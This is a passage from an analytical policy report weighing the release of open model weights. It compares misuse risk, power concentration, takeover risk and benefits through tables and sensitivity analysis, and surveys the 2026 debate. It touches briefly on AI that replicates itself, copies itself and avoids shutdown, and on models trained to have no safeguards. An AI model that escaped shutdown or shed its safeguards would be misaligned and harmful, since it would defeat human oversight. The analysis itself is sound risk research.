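| 0.6 points | 120 | 12 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 points | 600 | 60 | 12 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 6 points | 1,200 | 120 | 24 | 12 | 3 |

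The break-even ratio ranges from 0.01 to 1,200, so people who accept the same formula can reach opposite conclusions without making a mistake. In the middle row, a tenfold increase in protection against concentration lowers the break-even ratio from 12 to 1.2.

Adding the other two terms changes the number of cells in which release is better. The changes in takeover risk in this table are only 0.001 percentage points, or 1/30,000 of a 30% risk.

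| Terms included | Cells (of 25) where release is better, loss ratio 1 | The same, loss ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ΔM and ΔC only | 8 | 15 |
| Plus ordinary benefits of $6 billion a year | 12 | 17 |
| Plus those benefits and a 0.001-point fall in takeover risk | 16 | 20 |
| Plus those benefits and a 0.001-point rise in takeover risk | 3 | 12 |

Ordinary benefits change the verdict only where ΔM is 0.6 points or less. The rise in takeover risk changes it in many more cases. With that rise included, and at a loss ratio of 1, release is still better only where ΔC is 2 points and ΔM is 0.6 points or less.

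### Capability levels

The middle estimate of ΔM is an average based on a 25% chance that the model is good enough at biology to help novices make a known virus. ΔM would be 2.4 points if the developer knew that the model could do this, and close to zero if the developer knew that it couldn't. In the first case, the break-even ratio would rise from 1.9 to about 9.

This makes it useful to sort models by capability. The verdicts for every row except the last use ΔA = 0 because the sign of ΔA is so uncertain.

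| What the model can do | Plausible ranges over ten years | Usual verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives little uplift | ΔM up to 0.025 points; ΔC up to 0.05 | Release | Extra crime that costs more than users save, or later training that adds a dangerous ability |
| Helps novices with known biological threats | ΔM 0.5 to 9 points; ΔC 0.005 to 3.4 | Withhold, or give the weights to vetted researchers | A loss ratio above about 9, or DNA screening that stops most attackers |
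| Carries out multi-step cyberattacks, but adds no biological risk | ΔM up to 0.24 points, possibly negative; ΔC 0.005 to 3.4 | Release after a head start for defenders | Extra crime near the top of the range |
| Helps create new biological threats | ΔM 2 to 36 points; ΔC 0.005 to 3.4 | Withhold | A loss ratio above about 38, or defences that work against unfamiliar viruses |
| Greatly speeds up AI research, or replicates itself | ΔA +0.05 to +0.3 points, equivalent to 50 to 300 points of misuse risk | Withhold | Reliable methods for making AI systems behave as intended |

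The range for new threats comes from Righetti's scenario in which AI also helps attackers discover viruses. Based on the medians, AI then adds 48,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000, so the range is four times the one for known threats. Models this capable might also do more to prevent concentration, but the verdict would stay the same only if ΔC also rose fourfold.

There is little dispute about the top row. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a similar but more cautious view. Near the bottom, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues against publishing the weights of any system in its top tier because, however safe the original model was, people who have the weights may build things no one can control. People who agree about both ends of the table can still disagree about the rows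 between them, where the strongest open models now are.

**Hacking.** In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of building exploits, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit its hacking ability, and said it aims not to publish weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

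In biology, open models provide somewhere between little uplift and real help with known threats. They beat experts on written tests, and the gap with closed models was already small in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss then trailed OpenAI's frontier closed model by 1.2 percentage points on laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. But the one large laboratory trial found no clear benefit from the closed models of mid-2025, and nobody has repeated it with a 2026 model.

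**New threats and AI research.** None of the evaluations puts an open model in either of the last two rows. The AI research row is the most important to watch, because by March 2027 open models could match the closed ones that METR studied at Anthropic.

A developer with a borderline result should use the more dangerous row, since people can make an open model more dangerous after its release. The table applies when nothing similar is already available. A new model that only matches GLM-5.3 at hacking adds almost no risk, whichever row it belongs in.

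### Changing one input at a time

At a loss ratio of 3, the middle case favours release by 0.27 points of misuse risk. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Range | Withholding becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in annual epidemic risk if AI is capable enough | 0.4 to 2.3 points | Above 1.45 points |
| Chance that the model is capable enough | 5% to 75% | Above 36% |
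| Share of that rise that closed weights would prevent | 25% to 75% | Above 73% |
| Chance of concentration under closed control | 1% to 15% | Below 3.2% |
| Share of it that depends on exclusive access | 25% to 75% | Below 32% |
| Share of that which release would prevent | 2% to 30% | Below 6.4% |
| Loss ratio | 1 to 10 | Below 1.9 |
| Ordinary benefits per year | −$34 billion to $20 billion | Below −$7.5 billion |
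| Change in takeover risk | −0.005 to +0.005 points | Above +0.0003 points |
| Time until an open substitute | 6 months to 10 years | Never |

Changing any one of nine of the ten inputs can reverse the verdict, so the middle case is not a recommendation to release. Some of the thresholds are very close to the middle values. A developer who revised the chance that its model is capable enough from 25% to 40% would have to change its decision, and no existing evidence can distinguish between those two figures.

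### Inputs that move together

The time until a comparable open model appears never reverses the verdict, because a shorter wait shrinks every term by the same proportion. If the wait is six months, ΔM falls to 0.03 points, ΔC to 0.0125 and the value of B to 0.006. The break-even ratio is still 1.9, but the advantage of release falls from the equivalent of $135 billion to about $7 billion. Estimates of the lag between open and closed models suggest that a wait this short is usual. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that open model comparable to closed models released six months earlier on overall ability and four months earlier on cyber tasks.

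Timing can still matter if one effect arrives early. If all the danger of concentration falls within a two-year period that has already begun, ΔC for a six-month release is about 0.06 points, and the break-even ratio drops to 0.4. If instead the danger from misuse is twice as high in the first six months, because defenders have not had time to prepare, the ratio rises to 4.3.

The wait could also get much longer. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting tools that help find software flaws. If China applied these rules to model weights, an American developer's decision whether to release a model with strong hacking skills could matter for years.

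Other links between inputs do change the verdict:

- **Misuse that leads to tyranny.** If a misuse catastrophe had a 20% chance of ending in permanent emergency rule, ΔC would fall from 0.25 points to 0.13. The break-even ratio would then be 3.7, and someone with a loss ratio of 3 should withhold the weights.
- **Concentration that release can't prevent.** Raising the chance of concentration from 5% to 15% seems to strengthen the case for release, and by itself it lowers the break-even ratio to about 0.6. But concentration may be that likely only because a few insiders have a huge lead. If three-quarters of the danger then comes from exclusive access and release prevents just 2% of that, the ratio is 2.1, slightly higher than before.
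- **Capability.** A stronger model should do more good as well as more harm. If the chance that it really helps novices rises from 25% to 75%, ΔM triples. At a loss ratio of 3, ΔC would have to more than double, from 0.25 to 0.56 points, for release to stay worthwhile.

DNA screening has no such link, so halving ΔM in this way takes the break-even ratio from 1.9 to 0.7.

### Which inputs reverse the verdict most often

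The test uses all 243 combinations of low, middle and high values for the five inputs in the first table, because varying inputs around a single middle case gives too much weight to that case. Each input is ranked by how many of the 81 combinations of the other four give a different verdict when that input moves from its low value to its high one.

| Input | Share of combinations reversed | The same, with ΔA fixed at zero |
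|---|---|---|
| Change in takeover risk (ΔA) | 64% | |
| Concentration risk removed (ΔC) | 52% | 67% |
| Misuse risk added (ΔM) | 42% | 63% |
| Loss ratio | 22% | 22% |
| Ordinary benefits (B) | 9% | 22% |
| Time until a substitute, if it shrinks every effect equally | 0% | 0% |

Like the shares in Commey's scan, these percentages depend on the ranges and are not probabilities. The loss ratio ranks below ΔC partly because its range is only tenfold, while ΔC's is nearly 700-fold. If the loss ratio ran from 0.1 to 100, it would reverse 48% of the combinations, about as many as ΔC.

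The order is still a rough guide to where research would help. Most public argument and nearly all laboratory testing concern ΔM, but ΔC reverses the verdict at least as often, and its range is based on a few forecasts and a lot of guesswork. In Commey's model, which is mostly about cybersecurity, the benefits of access and the one-time loss from controlled access similarly affect the ranking at least as much as the speed of adversaries.

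### Robust regions and guesses

Some combinations of ΔM and ΔC give the same answer across the full ranges of the loss ratio and the ordinary benefits. Each cell below covers the nine combinations of loss ratio and ordinary benefits, with ΔA at zero.

| | ΔC low (0.005) | ΔC middle (0.25) | ΔC high (3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ΔM low (0.025)** | Release better in 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| **ΔM middle (0.6)** | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
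| **ΔM high (6)** | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

The verdict is unanimous in five of the nine cells. Someone who thinks release does almost nothing to prevent concentration should oppose publishing any model with a medium or high misuse risk. But those who accept the high estimate of ΔC should favour release when the misuse risk is low or medium, and usually when it is high.

This agreement mostly disappears when ΔA can be 0.005 points in either direction. Withholding is then always better only in the cell with high misuse risk and little protection against concentration. In every other cell, the verdict depends on whether release makes takeover slightly more or slightly less likely, which nobody knows.

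ΔA should be very close to zero for a model that is no better at AI research than the ones people can already download, or for one with a substitute a few weeks away, so not every release is a gamble on takeover. The gamble is greatest for a model well ahead of all the open ones. If a model can already replicate itself or greatly speed up AI research, the sign of ΔA is less doubtful, because the main effects of release all point towards more risk.

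So a decision-maker can be fairly confident in two cases. A developer can usually publish a model that adds little to what is already available, and should not release one that helps create new biological threats, speeds up AI research or spreads by itself. For a model that may give novices real help with known threats, the answer depends on a guess about ΔC, a guess about ΔA, or both.

### Waiting when the answer is close

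Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step, such as publishing weights. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

The middle case at a loss ratio of 3 meets all three. Release is better by 0.27 points on average. There is a 75% chance that the model can't really help novices, in which case release does 0.87 points of good, and a 25% chance that it can, in which case release does 1.53 points of harm. If a perfect test could show which is true before the benefits faded, publishing only after a reassuring result would be worth 0.75 × 0.87, or about 0.65 points, more than twice the value of publishing immediately.

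Delay uses up the period in which the model has no open rival, so the test has to be quick. In this example, waiting is worthwhile if at least 41% of the value of release would be left afterwards, so the test must take less than 59% of the time until a substitute appears. If the test gives the wrong answer one time in five, it must take less than 39% of that time.

| Time until a substitute | Longest test worth waiting for, if perfect | The same, if wrong one time in five |
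|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.3 months | 1.6 months |
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 4.7 months |
| 24 months | 14 months | 9.5 months |

An eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's would be worth the delay if a substitute were six months away. If the substitute were four months away, the trial would be worth the delay only if its result were very reliable, and a trial of that size does not give very reliable results. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, according to Axios. That was enough time for software safety tests but not for such a trial. A developer can shorten the delay by starting a trial before it finishes the model's other safety work.

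Waiting has no value if nothing learned in the meantime could change the decision. *Information and the concept of option value* states in its abstract that the value of keeping the option can't exceed the value of the information. In the middle case, a perfect and instant test would be worth about 0.38 points, or $190 billion. With a substitute due in six months, the test would be worth nearly $10 billion, still far more than any laboratory trial costs. But if a developer's doubt is about the sign of ΔA, no test now available would settle the question in a few months, so the developer would have to make the same guess after waiting.

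The case for delaying a release also depends on how information arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that the classic argument for postponing an irreversible step assumes that people learn with time whether or not they take it. Laboratory trials fit that assumption, but evidence about real attacks may not, because some of it appears only after somebody releases a model. Even then, a developer can learn from another company's release. Blanco reports that a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. This is weak evidence, but other developers got it without having to release a model themselves.

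Hosted access lets a developer learn without giving up the option to stop. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies deciding whether to adopt AI, treats a limited pilot as an alternative to committing or waiting, because the company learns from it and can still abandon the project. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption of a risky technology is best when society can learn about its risks over time. A developer can't publish weights gradually, but it can widen access in steps before publishing them.

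A developer near the boundary should therefore offer the model through a service, give the weights to a few vetted researchers if leaks are unlikely to matter for long, and run the test most likely to change its decision. It should also set a date for that decision, because a delay without one can turn into unjustified permanent closure, from which the developer may profit. Commey lists events that should reopen the decision before that date, including new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, and defenders' failure to deploy the protection they promised. New foreign weights would reduce the benefit of withholding, while the defenders' failure would be a reason to give them more help before publishing.

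## Whether the two sides disagree about probabilities or values

People can disagree about releasing a model because they expect different consequences or because they judge the same consequences differently. In the 2026 public debate, the two sides differ most clearly in the consequences they expect, especially whether wide access helps attackers more than defenders. Values most affect the conclusions of people who estimate that the benefits and harms of release are nearly equal.

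### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The fullest joint statement in favor of openness is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Amodei replied for Anthropic three days after the letter.

| Subject | The signatories | Amodei | Input affected |
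|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benefits | Wider access, more competition, more control for customers | Agrees, though on competition only for some uses | B |
| A ban on open weights | Against | Against | |
| Risks of release | "Real and distinct", since nobody can recall the weights | Potentially higher than for closed models, for the same reason | ΔM |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Wide access may help attackers more, above all in biology | ΔM |
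| Safeguards | Many outsiders can find faults and develop protections | Openness may make this harder | ΔM, ΔA |
| Concentration | A few closed models leave critical technology in few hands | The main danger is an authoritarian state with the strongest AI, whether or not it publishes weights | ΔC |
| Testing | In favour, with no call to make it compulsory | Compulsory for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed | All |

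The two sides agree about more than their quarrel suggested. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that even Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the letter's best-known supporter, wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models.

Amodei rejects stronger claims about safeguards and defence than the signatories made. He denies that open models "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that open models broaden defensive capability, which could be true even if they help attackers more. Amodei and the signatories therefore don't contradict each other on either point, but they lean toward opposite views of what is likely.

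They also have different dangers in mind. The letter's case for defence is about cybersecurity, and it never mentions biology. Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could quickly help people turn viruses into weapons, while defence would take years even in the best case. Both could be right, since patching software is usually faster than vaccinating people.

### Who gains from each position

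Huang's chip company could gain from open models, because cheaper models could shift more AI spending to hardware (The Straits Times, *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*, 2026). Many other signatories host open models or build products on them. Artzi is also sceptical of Hugging Face, which asked OpenAI for $100 million after the July break-in, a request that seemed to him to benefit its own platform.

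Axios notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that closed laboratories such as Anthropic stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. David Sacks and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun have both accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect it from competitors (both are quoted in The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*).

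Still, commercial interest doesn't predict who signed. Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, yet Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. The letter was easy to sign because it doesn't commit anyone to publishing weights. OpenAI signed soon after Axios reported that the company was warning policymakers about powerful open models. Within a week, OpenAI appeared on both sides of the supposed divide. On 28 July its chief scientist joined Amodei and more than a thousand other AI employees in a separate letter, which asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

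### People who don't fit either camp

Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, takes both catastrophes seriously. In April he warned that open models could become a greater danger than Anthropic's Mythos. But he objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure" when Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). He wants a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration and an agreement that includes China. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he credited open weights with sharing power and speeding up safety research, including his own group's.

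Elizabeth Seger holds a similar pair of views. In 2023 she and colleagues argued that some highly capable models would be too risky to release, at least initially. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, told *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. She need not have changed her mind, since the 2023 warning is about ΔM and the 2026 remark is about ΔC.

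LeCun thinks the dangers of open AI are "very widely overstated". In a speech at the UN, which Belshaw (2026) transcribes in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he argued that democracy is in more danger if a few companies' systems filter everything people read. He also said that language models are "not very smart" outside coding and mathematics. That exception weakens his case in cybersecurity, because hacking depends heavily on coding skill. LeCun also has a stake in the argument. He is promoting Project Tapestry, an effort to train a shared open model, and his new company is betting on a different kind of AI.

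Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan focus more on making society harder to damage than on restricting models. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by a critic, summarises their policy as reducing uncertainty and building resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In the calculation, resilience lowers ΔM for every model, including those already released.

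Some researchers favour openness for safety reasons. EleutherAI and Goodfire, which both study the inner workings of models, signed the July letter. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". A draft security policy from Educated Guesswork (2026) argues that people need open-weight models from developers they trust, because anyone using a hosted model must trust the provider with their data and trust the answers it returns.

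The same freedom also helps people who want models without safeguards. Casper, who works on making safeguards more robust, found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately trained to have none. The case that openness helps people invent safeguards is therefore stronger than the case that it helps keep them in place.

The next table maps these positions to the inputs. The placements are judgements, since none of these people gives figures for ΔM or ΔC.

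| | Misuse risk added (ΔM) | Concentration risk removed (ΔC) | Rule they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter's signatories | Small, because defenders gain too | Some, mostly through competition | No premature restrictions |
| Amodei | Possibly large, above all in biology | Little | Compulsory testing |
| LeCun | Very small | Large | Shared open platforms |
| Bengio | Large and growing | Some | A regulator and international agreements |
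| Seger | Too large for some models | Enough to be the best reason for openness | Withhold the riskiest models, at least at first |

The table has no column for the loss ratio because nobody in it states one. Amodei comes closest when he calls authoritarian AI his primary concern and misuse his secondary one, but that ranking may reflect both how likely and how bad he thinks each would be.

### The swap test

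One way to test whether two people disagree about probabilities or values is to swap their loss ratios and see whether their verdicts change. The table shows this swap for a hypothetical supporter of release with a loss ratio of 10 and an opponent with a loss ratio of 1. It uses three invented pairs of estimates, in percentage points over ten years, and leaves out ordinary benefits and takeover.

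| How far apart their probabilities are | Supporter's ΔM and ΔC | Opponent's ΔM and ΔC | Supporter's probabilities, opponent's loss ratio | Opponent's probabilities, supporter's loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.6 and 0.25 | 0.6 and 0.25 | Withhold | Release |
| Moderately apart | 0.3 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.2 | Release | Release |
| Far apart | 0.1 and 0.5 | 3 and 0.05 | Release | Withhold |

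When the two sides hold the same probabilities, swapping their loss ratios reverses both verdicts, so they disagree only about values. When their probabilities are far apart, swapping loss ratios changes neither verdict, because the opponent would need a loss ratio above 60 to favour release and the supporter one below 0.2 to oppose it. In the moderate case, the opponent would change sides after adopting either the supporter's probabilities or loss ratio, but the supporter would not change sides after either swap. With other figures, the supporter could be the one who changes sides.

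The public argument looks most like the bottom row. LeCun and Amodei seem to disagree about ΔM and ΔC in opposite directions, which multiplies the gap between their break-even points. The most worried quarter of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the risk of a major outbreak at least 200 times as high as the least worried quarter did. The tenfold difference in loss ratios assumed here is small by comparison. If people's loss ratios ranged from 0.1 to 100, values would decide many more cases.

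Amodei's position shows that inferring people's values from their verdict on release can be misleading. He may well think lasting tyranny is much worse than a pandemic. But if he also thinks release does little to prevent tyranny, a higher loss ratio hardly helps the case for release, and if he thinks release makes tyranny more likely (a negative ΔC), a higher ratio weakens that case.

Agreeing on the misuse risk alone might not end the disagreement either. If the opponent in the bottom row accepted the supporter's ΔM of 0.1 points, release would still add twice as much misuse risk as the concentration risk it removed. Ordinary benefits of $6 billion a year, worth 0.12 points, would then be enough for release to do more good than harm.

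Views on takeover can override all of this, as Greenblatt's did in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*.

### Studies of why people disagree about AI risk

No published survey appears to have asked supporters and opponents of open weights for both their probabilities and their loss ratios. The closest evidence comes from studies of disagreement about AI risk in general.

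Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal belief or a value. Of 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, 82% contradicted each other, mainly because of differing forecasts and causal beliefs. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

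This supports the view that probabilities matter most, with two reservations. First, almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad, so there is little room for values to differ. Values could differ more over a release, which may trade one kind of loss for another. Values and definitions played a much larger part when the podcast guests discussed AI's effects on human relationships. Second, speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them.

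One of LeCun's premises in that study is that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the technology industry, so nobody will gain a lasting, decisive advantage. This also complicates his case for openness, because if he is right, closed control is less likely to give one company unchecked power, which lowers ΔC. His worry about a few companies shaping what everyone reads would remain.

Structured debate has done little to bring estimates together. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants could summarise the other side's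 arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that in an earlier tournament, four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, also didn't materially move either side.

The two groups in the 2023 debate agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the worried group gave 40%. They disagreed mostly about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected it in 2045. That difference matters a great deal for a decision about releasing weights, because a danger centuries away adds almost nothing to a ten-year calculation.

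One sceptic thought the policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. People can therefore agree on what to do about a risk without agreeing on its size, as long as their estimates are on the same side of the break-even point.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute the dispute over open models to a mix of philosophical disagreement, confused concepts and poor evidence. They doubt that some of the philosophical tensions will be resolved while they are tied to commercial incentives.

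### Which disputes evidence could settle

The disputes about ΔM are the easiest to study directly. In biology, it would help to repeat the Active Site trial with a 2026 model. In cybersecurity, researchers could count the flaws that defenders fix and attackers exploit after a major open release. ΔC is much harder to study because nobody can run a trial of a coup. The best available evidence is about parts of the question, such as whether opposition groups can afford to run a frontier model.

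Other disagreements are about what to compare release with. The signatories argue against "relying solely on closed models", which would be a general policy of closure. Amodei compares releasing a model untested with testing it first. Someone can accept the signatories' case for open models in general and still think that releasing a particular model would be a mistake. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who has to look elsewhere for it. Forecasts of other developers' releases can answer that, and better estimates of the lag would help.

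Disputes over values are harder to resolve, but people can often state their values as inputs. LeCun compares limits on AI with limits on the printing press, and TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." Someone who values the freedom to run and alter the model for its own sake can add that value to B. In the middle case from the last section, with a loss ratio of 1, release falls short by 0.23 points of misuse risk, or about $11.5 billion a year. Valuing the freedom at about $1.40 a year for each person on Earth would close the gap. Someone who treats it as an absolute right won't accept any dollar value for it.

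For many people, concern about consent favors the opposite conclusion. If deaths imposed on people who never agreed to the risk count double, the break-even loss ratio in the middle case rises from 1.9 to 4.3. But Bengio's complaint about private individuals deciding for everyone else applies equally to companies that publish weights and companies that withhold them.

How much people trust an institution to control AI depends partly on how they expect it to behave. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies. Bengio would give a public agency more authority, so he presumably thinks it less likely to abuse its power. The past conduct of regulators and AI companies is evidence about the risk of abuse, and should change people's estimates of how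 likely closed control is to concentrate power.

Distrust can also lead people to see the irreversibility of a release, which safety advocates count as its main harm, as part of the benefit. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied an online forum for people who run models on their own computers, and found that some members welcomed releases because "enforcement becomes pointless" afterwards.

Özcan and colleagues disagree with Brooks about who should have to prove their case. Evidence can't settle that question, because people who agree on every estimate can still answer it differently. The question matters most when the evidence is poor.

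### What each side says would change its mind

Amodei wants tests to determine whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions training models with removable modules as one promising way to reduce it. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but don't say what would count as a demonstration. If a convincing laboratory trial would count, their standard is close to Amodei's.

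The sceptics in the 2023 debate rarely found theoretical arguments persuasive, but said they would change their estimates if they saw dangerous abilities demonstrated. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The worried group would be reassured if that didn't happen. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

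LeCun's UN speech doesn't mention any finding that would change his mind. Lambert, by contrast, has responded to events. In April he dismissed the alarm over Mythos in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, but the flaws disclosed in October made him less sure.

Compulsory testing is the most likely point of agreement. Brooks would accept it if necessary, and OpenAI, which signed the letter, wants a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. But a closed model can pass a test with the help of filters and account monitoring, which private copies of an open model lack. If a model is safe only with those protections, a regulator would have to either ban the release of its weights or allow a release it knows to be dangerous. Neither the signatories nor Amodei says which it should do.
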